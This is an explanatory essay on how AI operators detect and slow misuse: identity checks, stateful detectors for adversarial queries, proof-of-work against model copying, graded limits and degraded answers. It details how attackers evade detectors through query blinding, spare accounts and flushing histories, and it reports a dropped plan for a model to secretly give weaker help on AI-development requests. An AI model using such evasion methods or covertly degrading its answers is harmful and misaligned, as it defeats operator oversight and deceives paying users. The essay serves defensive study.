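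OpenAI's Daybreak has two levels. With Daybreak Blue, certain models refuse fewer requests for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply if they are adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and register at least one physical security key. OpenAI then disables password logins and email or text-message codes for that account. Daybreak Red adds models specialised in security and is open only to approved organisations. One of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval, and API requests to it must come from approved network addresses.

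Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October 2026, describes three tiers of access. Individuals and organisations can apply for Defense Access. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised break-in tests, with at most 75 approved users each. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids, with at most 25 users, and Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still get Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, and can document recent work. A determined attacker could prepare such a firm in advance, but setting up a second firm would cost far more than buying a second SIM card.

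Both programmes also try to stop anyone but the holder from using an account. Until 15 December 2026, Anthropic's lowest tier accepts API keys only if they expire within seven days, so a thief who copies one can use it for a week at most. After that date the tier won't accept API keys at all, and the upper tiers already require customers to disable them. A hardware key protects the login but not a session token copied afterwards. OpenAI's list of approved addresses can block a copied token if it is used from any other address.

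The programmes keep hidden users away from the model. OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak access or build it into products for outsiders. Anthropic requires approved firms to get separate permission to serve clients, and those clients can't send prompts to the model or see its raw answers.

The second premise is fairly secure for these accounts but much weaker for ordinary accounts, which Anthropic says are enough for everyday secure software development. Someone who wants to copy a model's general abilities or search for a jailbreak can use ordinary accounts without applying to either programme.

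### Privacy and exclusion

*OpenAI Non-Announcement*, written by a developer, raises the concern that a verification company might go bankrupt and auction off users' biometric data, or lose it to hackers. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet legal and safety obligations, and doesn't train models on it. Persona, which carries out the checks, holds the ID and selfie images under a contract that limits their use. Anthropic can look at the records, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy the images. These promises address misuse by Anthropic, but hackers could still steal the images from Persona.

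An operator could reduce that risk by asking for less information. To enforce a request limit, it needs to know whether two accounts belong to the same person, but not who that person is. OpenAI's scrambled identifiers already work this way for returning users, although they can't show that one person hasn't registered twice. Vetted programmes need more information because they also judge whether someone does legitimate security work. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

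*A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes broad legal requirements for AI companies to identify their customers. It argues that regulators would struggle to separate dangerous security work from routine work and would probably make the rules too broad, which could drive companies out of the field. It recommends that governments first try heavier penalties, better enforcement and better security practices. But it accepts that identity checks may make sense in narrow cases, such as early access to the most advanced systems for use in critical areas. The OpenAI and Anthropic programmes are close to that exception, since most customers can keep using ordinary models without applying, but checks on new accounts are harder to fit into it.

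Some people pass an identity check and are still refused access. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* is a first-person account of passing the ID check and then being refused access to advanced models, without an explanation or another try. OpenAI's *API organization verification* lists common reasons for failure, such as a blurry document or a photo that doesn't match the selfie, but these don't help someone whose documents were fine. Anthropic lets people retry a failed identity check and contact its staff if they still can't pass. Applicants it turns down for the security programme can reapply after seven days.

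Appeals don't help people whom the operator excludes because of where they live. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes researchers in places such as China, where leading American companies don't offer their models, and others who can't afford prices set for businesses. Unofficial resellers serve both groups. Stricter checks at sign-up may therefore send more honest users to resellers, where the operator can't tell them apart from attackers.

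## Recognising an attack from a history of requests

Cheap accounts are less of a problem if the operator can recognise an attack soon after it begins, because each account then gives the attacker only a few requests. Attacks are easiest to recognise on image classifiers, because someone searching for an adversarial example has to send many near-copies of one picture, which most customers don't do.

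### Deciding whether two pictures are alike

A computer can measure how far apart two pictures are by squaring the difference at every pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. This distance doesn't correspond well to what people see. Adding 0.05 to each of the 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 pixel colour picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a distance of 0.05 × √3072, or about 2.77, but a person would see only a slightly brighter picture. In one of the unmodified attacks that Chen and colleagues tested, neighbouring pictures were about 0.03 apart. They concluded that an attacker could too easily evade a detector that relied on pixel distances.

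They therefore trained a small neural network, the encoder, to turn each picture into a vector of 256 numbers, so that pictures that look alike to a person get vectors that lie close together. The training used pairs of pictures. One pair consisted of a picture and an altered copy of it, for example rotated, shifted or brightened. The other consisted of two unrelated pictures. If e₁ and e₂ are the vectors of the first pair and e₃ and e₄ those of the second, training tries to make this quantity small:

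L = ‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

The first term penalises the encoder for placing a picture far from its altered copy, and the second for placing unrelated pictures closer together than a margin m.

For each new request, the detector then does the following:

1. It encodes the picture as a vector.
2. It finds the 50 nearest vectors in the history of the same account and averages their distances from the new one.
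3. It flags the request as part of an attack if the average is below a threshold.
4. It adds the vector to the history, or clears the history if it has just flagged an attack.

Using 50 neighbours is a compromise. With more neighbours, the detector can use a higher threshold without flagging more honest requests, which forces an attacker to make the pictures more different from each other. But the detector can't flag anything until the history contains that many requests, and beyond about 50 neighbours the threshold rises only slowly.

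Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1 per cent of their training pictures if somebody sent them all in random order. At that rate, a customer who sends 1,000 unrelated pictures would get one false flag on average. The true number is probably lower, because a short history contains fewer pictures that happen to be similar. Still, a customer would lose their account after one false flag if the operator cancels accounts at the first detection, and Chen and colleagues accepted that an operator may need a lower rate in practice.

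### What a detection costs the attacker

Both unmodified attacks eventually succeeded every time, but the detector flagged the longer one 6,377 times on average and the shorter one 288 times. The attacker loses an account with each detection and starts the next account with an empty history, so the shorter attack would take about 288 accounts.

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* that a detector of this type can raise at most one alarm for every k + 1 requests, where k is the number of neighbours, because it needs k stored requests before it can judge the next one and clears the history after each alarm. With k = 50, the maximum is 14,720 / 51, or about 289 alarms, for the shorter attack and 325,200 / 51, or about 6,376, for the longer one. The detector therefore caught both attacks at practically every opportunity, but its design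 lets an attacker make 50 requests from each new account without risking an alarm.

The two modified versions of the longer attack, with about 13,500 requests each, use a technique that Chen and colleagues named query blinding to escape their detector. The attacker alters each picture before sending it, so that the requests look less alike, and hopes that the classifier still gives the same label. Simple alterations achieved little. The version that varied the brightness triggered 264 detections, which is again one for every 51 requests. The most effective version used a neural network trained to make the alterations. It triggered 97 detections, so each account lasted for about 138 requests. Against a detector that used pixel distances instead of the encoder, the same attack would have triggered only 12 detections. (One other attack had a lower count, with 82 detections, but succeeded so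 rarely that each success would have cost far more accounts.)

At $0.26 each, the price of an American phone check, 97 accounts cost about $25.

Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who has only one account and wants to avoid detection. They assumed, in the attacker's favour, that the attacker knows in advance which requests would trigger an alarm. Just before each of the 97 alarms would occur, the attacker has to get the old requests out of the history. How long that takes depends on how the operator stores them.

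If the operator deletes each request after 100 hours, the attacker has to wait 100 hours each time, so the whole attack takes 97 × 100 = 9,700 hours, or just over 13 months. If the operator keeps the last 10,000 requests instead, the attacker can push out the old ones each time by sending 10,000 unrelated pictures. Those 97 × 10,000 = 970,000 requests would have cost about $1,500 at Google's price of $1.50 per thousand. Without the detector, the same attack would have cost about $20.

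The difference between the two kinds of history is larger than these figures show. At Google's limit of 1,800 requests a minute, an attacker can send 970,000 requests in nine hours. A history of fixed length therefore causes little delay unless the operator also sets a strict request limit. Under a limit of 1,000 requests a day, the attacker would need more than two and a half years to push out the old requests. A longer history is cheap to store. If a customer sent pictures at Google's maximum rate for 100 hours, the vectors would fill about 5.5 gigabytes, which would have cost the operator 14 cents a month.

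An attacker who can open more accounts has no reason to accept the delay or the expense. Each round of 10,000 unrelated pictures costs $15, so a new account is the better choice whenever it costs less than that. With 97 accounts at $0.26 each, the attack costs about $45 including the requests, with no waiting. The figures of 13 months and $1,500 are therefore realistic only if the operator has made second accounts expensive or hard to get.

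### One history for all users

A separate history for each account starts empty, so an attacker can avoid comparison with earlier pictures by changing accounts. An operator can prevent this by comparing each request with the requests of all users, but a busy service then has to search a very large history every time. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, found that comparing one medium-sized picture with a million others pixel by pixel took a server 23 minutes.

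Their system, Blacklight, makes the search fast by giving each picture a fingerprint. It rounds the colour values coarsely, so that small changes disappear, and lays them out in one long row. It then takes every run of 20 consecutive values, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. A hash function converts each run into a number that is the same for identical runs but unrelated for runs that differ even slightly. Blacklight mixes in a secret random value so that outsiders can't predict the results. The fingerprint consists of the top 50 numbers, and Blacklight flags a picture if more than 25 of them also appear in the fingerprint of any single earlier picture.

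Li and colleagues proved limits on how often this goes wrong. If two pictures differ in D of their N runs, the number of matches in a fingerprint of S numbers is on average at most

S × (N − D) / N

If half the runs differ, at most about 25 of the 50 numbers match, which is too few for a flag. Changing one colour value affects only 20 of the 3,053 runs, so nearly all of the fingerprint stays the same. To get below the threshold, an attacker has to change values all over the picture, which makes it harder to keep the changes small.

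Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with five attacks on four image classifiers, one for handwritten digits, one for traffic signs and two for everyday objects. Blacklight detected every attack. It needed an average of two to seven requests to detect four of them, and 19 to 48 to detect the boundary attack, which starts from a different picture and approaches the target slowly. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate pictures. When it rejected every request it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 requests.

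Li and colleagues also ran the attacks against Chen and colleagues' detector. It raised its first alarm after 52 to 54 requests, and between 78 and 100 per cent of the attacks succeeded even though it rejected the flagged requests. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Chen and colleagues had relied on the operator to cancel the flagged account. Their detector can flag at most one request in 51, so rejecting only the flagged requests will always let about 98 per cent of an attack through. Li and colleagues assumed that attackers have as many accounts as they want. That assumption is right if accounts are cheap, and Blacklight is then clearly better, but 288 detections may be enough protection if each account requires a passport.

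Pooling also lets the operator stop an attack without suspending anyone, because Blacklight can reject a request without identifying its sender. It then matters much less whether a new identity is hard to obtain, which is the second premise of the argument for per-user measures.

A shared history also has disadvantages. When thousands of people upload the same popular photograph, their requests match each other, even though no single customer has sent it twice. If the history has a fixed length, it covers less time when the service is busier. Rashid and Such kept the last 10,000 requests of all users in their experiments with MalProtect, and a single customer at Google's limit could replace all of them in less than six minutes. Blacklight instead keeps everything until a regular reset, for example once a day. The fingerprints of a million requests take up about two gigabytes.

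### When similarity is not enough

MalProtect defends classifiers that distinguish malicious from harmless software. These classifiers represent a program as a list of features it has or lacks, such as whether it contacts a certain network address. The attacker starts with a malicious program and adds features found in harmless programs until the classifier labels it harmless. Because a program can gain many features and still work as before, two requests from the same attack may look quite different.

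Rashid and Such therefore combined several indicators. One measures how close a request is to earlier requests, and another counts how many features they share, since the attacker has to keep the malicious part of the program. Others check whether the program has unusually many features. MalProtect also uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder is trained on legitimate programs, it reconstructs unusual ones badly, so a large error is a warning sign. A small model trained on simulated attacks combines all these scores to predict whether an attack is in progress.

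In tests on three collections of Android and Windows software, MalProtect reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 84, 96 and 98 per cent, and detected them after five, seven and two requests. Early detection matters because most attacks needed no more than 100 requests. MalProtect's decisions depended most on the autoencoder's error and less on similarity. Three detectors from other fields, including an adapted version of Chen and colleagues', did much worse. Attackers still succeeded against them more than 60 per cent of the time in most cases, so a method that works almost perfectly on pictures can evidently fail on other kinds of input.

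### Honest users who send similar pictures

Blacklight's false-positive rate of under 0.1 per cent comes from standard collections of test pictures, which mostly show different things. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* includes a test with camera stills. The researchers built 100 sequences of each of four kinds, each with 50 requests, and counted how many each detector flagged. In the table, the first number is for a classifier of small pictures and the second for a classifier of larger ones.

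| Sequences, 100 of each kind | Blacklight, recommended settings | Blacklight, retuned for accuracy | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One picture with random noise added | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With its recommended settings, Blacklight flagged nearly every camera. After the researchers retuned it, it no longer flagged the cameras but missed about half of the attacks.

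Like Blacklight, the new method groups similar requests, but it then also examines the classifier's answers. If the first picture in a group is labelled "dog", the method takes the classifier's confidence in "dog" for every picture in the group, in order of arrival. An attacker chooses each picture based on earlier answers, so this confidence tends to drift during an attack. The researchers expect it to vary randomly when the pictures come from a camera. They use a standard statistical test, the Ljung–Box test, to check whether the values depend on earlier ones, and they flag the group if random values would produce such a strong pattern less than 2.5 per cent of the time. The operator can do this even if its customers receive only labels, because the model computes the confidence scores anyway.

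This is a sensible idea, and the camera results are much better than Blacklight's. But no false alarms in 100 sequences is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, and during tuning the test flagged 2 per cent of harmless sequences at the setting the researchers chose. The test can run on as few as 15 requests. A camera that sends one picture a second produces 5,760 separate groups of that size a day, so a 2 per cent rate would mean about 115 false alarms. It also seems optimistic to expect a camera's scores to vary at random. The classifier's confidence that a picture shows a car may well decline steadily for an hour as the car park gets dark, and the test is designed to detect a steady decline.

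The second step also takes time. On average, the method needed 20 requests to identify an attack on the small pictures and 45 on the larger ones, whereas Blacklight usually needed fewer than ten in its own tests. Even 45 requests is early in an attack that takes thousands. Another approach, Boundary Detection, flags accounts whose pictures often leave the classifier almost undecided between two labels. The same researchers say this warning may come too late, because an attacker who has reached that border is already close to success.

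### Attackers who know about the detector

A detector that works against ordinary attacks may still do badly against attackers who adapt to it. Li and colleagues tested their detector, Blacklight, against such attackers. When the attackers added noise to each picture or shifted and rotated it, Blacklight still detected every attack that succeeded. Li and colleagues also considered an attacker who stops after every rejection and resumes when Blacklight next clears its history. With a reset every 24 hours, the fastest of the five attacks would have taken about three years. To imitate much more efficient future attacks, they kept only 50 requests from each attack, and Blacklight still detected at least 89 per cent of the attacks.

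Blacklight did worse when the attacker could change the picture more visibly. When the changes were four times the usual size, it detected two of the attacks only 40 per cent of the time. Requiring 15 matching numbers instead of 25 brought detection of one attack back up to 95 per cent, but left the other at 40 per cent and raised the false-positive rate to 0.74 per cent.

These tests were too easy. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against such defences from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent.

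An operator could respond by lowering the similarity threshold, but would then flag more honest users. Designers had usually chosen their encoders and thresholds by trial and error. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* derives upper bounds on the share of attacks that a broad class of detectors can catch at a given false-positive rate. Better tuning therefore can't remove all of the trade-off, but a similarity measure that better separates an attacker's pictures from honest ones can still help.

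Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to build one in *AdvQDet*. They started with the image encoder of CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and their captions, and trained it further on pairs of altered copies of the same picture. In some pairs, they had also turned both copies into adversarial examples. The encoder learned to place the members of each pair close together, so that an attacker's alterations would make less difference. AdvQDet compares each request with a shared history, and if it finds a match, it can repeat the answer it gave to the earlier picture. An attacker then learns nothing new, while an honest user usually still gets a correct answer. Wang and colleagues report that AdvQDet detected seven attacks more than 99 per cent of the time within five requests, and that it withstood three kinds of adaptive attack, including one aimed at CLIP.

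Rashid and Such gave their adaptive attacker complete knowledge of MalProtect, and it tried to make each program look more normal by adding fewer features at a time and removing others. These changes made no significant difference to the attacker's success rate, and sometimes lowered it, because the attacker was removing the same harmless features that had helped to fool the classifier. The test covered only the two Android collections because features couldn't be removed in the Windows data's format.

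The researchers who proposed the method based on confidence scores tested their own system against the 2023 technique, using 20 pictures for each classifier. No attack succeeded within 50,000 requests. This is limited evidence for the method, because the same attacks also did fairly poorly against Blacklight, failing every time on the small pictures and succeeding in 35 and 55 per cent of cases on the larger ones, compared with nearly 100 per cent in 2023. The attackers in this test may have been weaker, or may have needed more requests. The test also covered only the first step, which looks for similar pictures. It didn't include an attacker who tries to hide the pattern in the confidence scores, although the cameras rely on the second step for protection.

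In all three cases, the designers of the defence also chose and ran the attacks. Li and colleagues had done the same and reported excellent results, but three years later others broke their defence. An operator can expect one of the newer detectors to catch known attacks early, but would be unwise to count on the same performance against an attacker who has studied it.

### Copying a model and putting it to other uses

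A person who wants to copy a model has less reason to send near-copies of one picture, because varied inputs usually reveal more. PRADA, a detector made for this kind of attack, measures the distances between one account's requests and raises an alarm when a statistical test shows that they don't follow a bell curve, on the assumption that an honest user's would. Chen and colleagues objected that an attacker can add dummy requests until the distances fit the curve. Rashid and Such found that PRADA wrongly flagged a high share of harmless programs in nearly all of their software collections, and suspected that it was treating most requests as attacks. They were testing it on a task it wasn't designed for, so their result is weak evidence of how well it detects copying, but it does show that the distances between honest requests don't always follow a bell curve.

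Distances between requests are not much help in detecting someone who copies a model by sending it ordinary photographs, as any customer might. Such an account is suspicious for its volume of requests, perhaps together with an unusually broad range of subjects.

Checking for similar requests works better against adversarial reprogramming, in which the attacker gets a model to do a different job for free. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on animals and everyday objects. The attacker surrounds each medical image with a frame that makes the classifier sort the images by diagnosis, so that a label such as "goldfish" stands for a type of skin lesion. An attacker who doesn't know the model's parameters has to send many similar pictures to design the frame. Zheng and colleagues applied Chen and colleagues' detector and found it highly effective. It was less effective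 when the attacker first designed the frame on another model and used the target only for the final adjustments, though they still considered it a valuable deterrent.

### Language models and requests that look nothing alike

None of these experiments involved a language model. Chen and colleagues thought that their approach might extend to other kinds of input with a suitable encoder, and Li and colleagues left language for future work. Detectors designed for pictures did poorly on software, which suggests that adapting them to language may not be easy.

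Among attacks on language models, the search for a jailbreak is the most similar to the dog pictures, because the attacker keeps rewording one question. An encoder that places texts with the same meaning close together could recognise these attempts even if they have few words in common, and pooling the request history of all accounts could expose attempts spread across several of them. But honest people also reword their questions. A nurse who is refused an answer about a dangerous dose of a medicine may well try again four or five times, and those requests would look much like an attacker's.

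In other kinds of misuse, the requests don't resemble each other. Someone writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money, might ask on Monday for code that lists the files in a folder, on Wednesday for code that encrypts a file, and on Friday for a polite payment reminder. Programmers and office workers ask for such things every day. Only the combination is suspicious, and the operator can't check every combination, because 1,000 requests from one account can form about 166 million sets of three.

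The operator can instead collect weak evidence over time. Suppose an automatic check raises an alert in 1 per cent of honest users' conversations and 10 per cent of an attacker's. A single alert means very little, but the operator could investigate every account with at least four alerts in 50 conversations. If the alerts are independent, this rule catches 75 per cent of attackers and flags only about 0.16 per cent of honest users.

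Even so, most of the suspects could be innocent. If the service has 100,000 honest users and 100 attackers, the operator would investigate about 160 honest users and 75 attackers. In reality the alerts would not be independent, because the nurse and the professional security tester would trigger the check repeatedly because of their work, while most other users would never trigger it.

An attacker could also defeat this rule by using several accounts. If the attacker spreads the 50 conversations over ten accounts, with five in each, the chance that any account reaches four alerts is about half a per cent. With pictures, Blacklight can avoid this problem by using a shared history, because two requests from the same attack resemble each other no matter who sends them. The file-listing code and the payment reminder don't resemble each other, so the operator can add up the evidence only after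 discovering that the accounts belong together, for example from a shared payment card or device.

Resellers can cause false alarms. When hundreds of people share one account, harmless requests from different customers can together look like steps in one planned attack.

Collecting evidence also takes time, and the third premise requires the attack to be detectable before it succeeds. In the example, an attacker who needs only ten conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of triggering four alerts before finishing.

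## Raising the cost for suspicious users without refusing them

Suspending everyone caught by the rule of four alerts in 50 conversations would shut out mostly honest users, but leaving them all alone would let the attackers continue. When the evidence is this weak, the operator can instead make the service slower, more expensive or less informative for suspects. Honest suspects can keep working with some inconvenience, while attackers have to decide whether the attack is still worth the effort.

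### A puzzle before each answer

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, designed a measure of this kind against people who copy a model by collecting its answers. The user's computer has to solve a puzzle before it receives an answer, and the puzzles get harder if the user draws more information from the model than an honest user would. Requiring such puzzles is called proof of work. An early proposal was to use it against junk email, since a small puzzle per message adds little work for someone who sends ten messages but a lot for someone who sends a million.

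The operator needs an estimate of how much each answer gives away. Dziedzic and colleagues split the training data into 50 or 250 parts, depending on the model, and trained a separate model on each part. These models vote on the label for every request. If 48 out of 50 vote "dog", the answer is obvious and reveals little about the training data. If 26 vote "dog" and 24 vote "cat", the answer depends on details of the data that a copier doesn't have. To measure this, the operator calculates how likely random noise in the count would be to change the winner:

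½ Σ erfc((n_w − n_i) / 2σ)

Here n_w is the number of votes for the winner, n_i the number for each other label, and σ the size of the noise. As the winner's lead grows, erfc falls from 1 towards 0. With σ = 2, the value used with 50 voting models, the 26–24 split gives a probability of 24 per cent and the 48–2 split practically zero. A formula from differential privacy, which measures how much an output can reveal about individual training examples, converts this probability into a privacy loss. The operator adds up these losses for each account. The votes are used only to set the puzzle, and the answer still comes from the original model, so it is as accurate as before.

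To set the difficulty, the operator uses records of honest customers to predict the total cost after any number of requests. If an account's actual total differs from the prediction by x, the next puzzle should take time a^x. Dziedzic and colleagues chose a = 1.0075, so the time doubles whenever x grows by about 93.

To set the puzzle, the operator sends a string of characters, and the user's computer tries different endings until a hash of the string and the ending starts with k zeros in binary. This takes 2^k attempts on average, or about a million for k = 20, and each extra zero doubles the work. The operator can check the solution by computing a single hash.

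The operator also has to do more computation. Labelling 64 pictures took a quarter of a second without the votes, and one to two seconds with them for the two larger models.

### What honest users and copiers paid

The table shows the results for a classifier of everyday objects that was right 95.6 per cent of the time.

| Who sends the requests | Requests | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
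|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | – |
| Copier with photos of other objects | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 6.6 hours | 64% |
| Copier with photos of other objects | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 88% |
| Copier with computer-generated pictures | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87% |
| Copier with photos of the right objects | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 92% |

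The honest user waited 23 per cent longer. The increase was 14 per cent with a classifier for handwritten digits and 3 per cent with one for house numbers. Copiers who used photos of other objects waited more than 160 times as long, but a day of computing is still little effort for a useful copy of a valuable model.

The copier with the right photos made the best copy, and the defence burdened this copier hardly more than an honest user. The copier's requests were ordinary, and the training method also learned from an equal number of unlabelled photos. On the digit classifier, the same method needed only 100 answers to produce a copy that was right 98 per cent of the time. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that an attacker may not be able to collect suitable pictures. That seems plausible for medical scans, but photos of dogs and trucks are easy to find.

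The results for honest users also assume, generously, that their pictures are a random sample of the kind the model was built for. In the 9,000-request comparison, the copier's total cost was only 18 per cent higher than the honest user's, and that difference was enough to turn three minutes into 6.6 hours. An honest customer with slightly blurred photos might exceed the predicted cost by as much. Customers with unusually easy pictures can get harder puzzles too, because the formula ignores whether the cost is above or below the prediction. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest using a range of expected costs if honest customers vary a lot.

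They also tested a copier who knows in advance how hard a puzzle each picture will trigger and sends the pictures with the easiest ones. In a version of the system that estimated difficulty differently, this copier made 25,000 requests to the house-number classifier in 254 seconds, while a copier who chose pictures at random took almost three days. The resulting copy was right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for random choice. On the other two classifiers, choosing easy pictures cut the time by only about half. Few attackers would know the exact difficulties, but the house-number result shows that a copier can sometimes avoid the puzzles almost entirely.

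### Many accounts and fast computers

Extra accounts could help an attacker against the version that Dziedzic and colleagues tested, because the difficulty of the puzzles depends on each account's own total. They argue that extra accounts don't help, since the attacker still has to solve the puzzles on each one. But if the formula gives seconds, an account with an excess of 1,000 faces a puzzle of about 29 minutes, while ten accounts, each with an excess of 100, face puzzles of about two seconds each. The operator could instead set the difficulty from each request alone. Spreading requests over several accounts would then not reduce the attacker's work, but an honest user would get a hard puzzle for a single ambiguous picture. Dziedzic and colleagues proposed this method but left the testing for later.

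A fast computer solves the puzzles sooner, and an attacker with ten computers can work on ten puzzles at once, so the burden is greatest for honest users with old phones. One alternative is proof of elapsed time, in which a secure processor certifies that it has waited for a set period. This uses less electricity and removes the advantage of a faster chip, but it requires special hardware or a cloud service that has it. In a blog post about their method, Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot also suggest charging more for requests that reveal more. A higher price works on any device, but if a thief uses a stolen account, the account holder pays.

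The operator can't keep the puzzles secret, since the user's software has to solve them. It is also unclear how to use this method with a language model, which has no short list of labels to vote on.

### Limits that tighten with suspicion

OWASP suggests adjusting request limits to risk. Suppose a shop has 5,000 product photos to label each day, and an attacker sends 5,000 requests a day in an attack that needs 14,720. The operator uses Chen and colleagues' detector, which flags about 20 in every 1,000 of the attacker's requests and at most about one in 1,000 of the shop's. It doesn't suspend anyone, but reviews each account after every 1,000 requests and sets the daily limit as follows:

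- up to 5 flags: 5,000 requests
- 6 to 10 flags: 1,000 requests
- more than 10 flags: 100 requests

| Rule | Honest shop | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 a day for everyone | Labels all its photos | Finishes in 3 days |
| 1,000 a day for everyone | Labels a fifth of its photos | Finishes in 15 days |
| Graded limit | Drops to 1,000 for about one day a year | Needs about four and a half months |

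The graded limit separates these two users by their flags, which no uniform limit can do because both send the same number of requests. If it wrongly restricts the shop, the shop regains its full allowance after the next 1,000 requests.

The figures assume that false flags are independent, which is roughly right for product photos but quite wrong for the car-park camera. The detector would flag the camera's near-identical pictures about as often as the attacker's, and for the camera a limit of 100 pictures a day is little better than a suspension. An attacker who disguises requests well enough to have only one in 138 flagged would average about seven flags per 1,000 requests and mostly stay in the middle tier. With 15 accounts, the attacker could finish before any account's limit fell, for about $4 in American phone checks. The operator could prevent this by giving new accounts a low limit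 and raising it after some weeks without flags, but this would also restrict honest new users.

A graded limit is gentler than a single cut-off, such as the one in *ML Defense*. That paper, by Hou, Qian and colleagues, proposes a system that estimates how closely the information a user has collected resembles the training data, and rejects all of that user's requests once the resemblance passes a threshold. The system assumes that users don't work together. If they might, Hou and colleagues suggest treating all customers as a single user, which has the same drawback as a cap on everyone's total requests.

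An operator can safely tell users that their limit has been lowered, since they will see the rejected requests anyway. Honest users need to know so that they can plan their work or complain.

### Slower answers

An operator can also delay every answer to a suspicious account. A ten-second delay adds 41 hours to an attack that sends 14,720 requests one at a time. But if the attacker sends them in batches of 100, the delay adds only about 25 minutes, so the operator also has to limit how many requests an account can have waiting at once. Without that limit, a delay does even less against someone copying a language model, because the prompts usually don't depend on earlier answers and can all be sent at once.

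How much a delay harms a wrongly suspected user depends on what they are doing. A company that processes invoices overnight may not notice an extra ten seconds per request, but a person chatting with a language model will, and a program that makes 200 calls in sequence will take more than half an hour longer. If the operator passes the delay off as ordinary congestion, a developer might spend days looking for a fault in their own software.

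### Answers with less detail

The operator can stop sending confidence scores to suspicious accounts and return only labels. Two of the copying methods that Dziedzic and colleagues tested send the same kind of pictures, but one uses scores and the other only labels, so comparing them shows roughly how much this hinders the attacker. Without scores, the copy of the digit classifier was right 93 per cent of the time instead of 99. The copy of the everyday-object classifier was right 78 per cent of the time after 30,000 requests, instead of 88. The method with computer-generated pictures needs the scores, but four of the six methods they list work with labels alone. Rounding the scores is an even weaker defence than removing them, since Hou and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks still succeeded against rounded scores.

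An honest customer may need the model's confidence scores. A clinic might send every scan with a confidence below 90 per cent to a specialist, and without scores it would have to send all of them or none. The clinic would notice missing scores, but it might not notice that scores had been rounded.

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and copiers use this reasoning as training material. The operator can hide it. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks, says Anthropic* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that restricting access to the reasoning had cut the amount copiers extract by a factor of 10 to 100. Hiding the reasoning also stops honest users from seeing where an argument went wrong.

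### Withdrawing one feature

OWASP lists disabling particular tools among the possible responses to suspicious use. If the operator suspects that someone is writing ransomware, it could stop the model from running code for that account but still let it write and explain text. The attacker then has to test the program elsewhere, which is inconvenient but rarely stops them. If the suspicion is wrong, a programmer loses a feature they may use all day, while a nurse might never miss it. The operator can tell the user which tool is unavailable without explaining why.

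Another option is to answer suspicious requests with a weaker model. Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic released in June 2026, has automatic checks for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. When a check flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that with the checks switched on, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, so an attacker loses the benefit of the newer model. Because the checks judge requests rather than accounts, a mistake affects only one answer. In one such mistake, a journalist received the weaker model after asking "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

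### Covert and announced degradation

Anthropic tells users when Opus 4.8 has taken over, but it originally planned for Fable 5 to give less effective help with requests about developing advanced language models, without users being able to see this. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes this plan from the first version of the system card. Anthropic would have altered prompts or adjusted the model itself, and expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

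Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called such a model "categorically misaligned", and other critics worried that academics couldn't measure its abilities properly. Anthropic dropped the plan a day after the release. It said it had "made the wrong trade-off", according to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*, and promised that these requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 as well.

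The critics' main objection to any hidden measure is that customers pay for a service and unknowingly receive a worse one, so they can't complain, switch providers or correct for the error. Even customers the operator never suspects have reason to wonder whether a bad answer was deliberate.

The argument against openness is that it helps attackers adapt. Someone who receives a notice with each suspicious request can reword it until the notice disappears, much as someone attacking an image classifier searches for the border between "dog" and "truck". Some attackers adapt quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign in which the copier redirected nearly half its traffic to a new model within 24 hours of the model's release. The copier was responding to a new product, not a warning, but this suggests that a serious copier would also act on warnings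 within days.

Secretly degrading answers may deceive honest users more than attackers. An attacker who suspects it can send the same prompts from a second account and compare the answers, but an ordinary customer has no reason to do this. The comparison takes some effort because a language model's answers vary anyway, but a company that collects answers for training has good reason to check their quality.

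Some measures depend on secrecy. OWASP suggests adding noise to the output, and Dziedzic and colleagues describe defences that give wrong labels for pictures unlike the training data. Someone copying the model could discard the wrong labels if they knew which ones they were. These measures are also the most dangerous for honest users who come under suspicion, since a clinic with an unusual scanner could receive false diagnoses and act on them.

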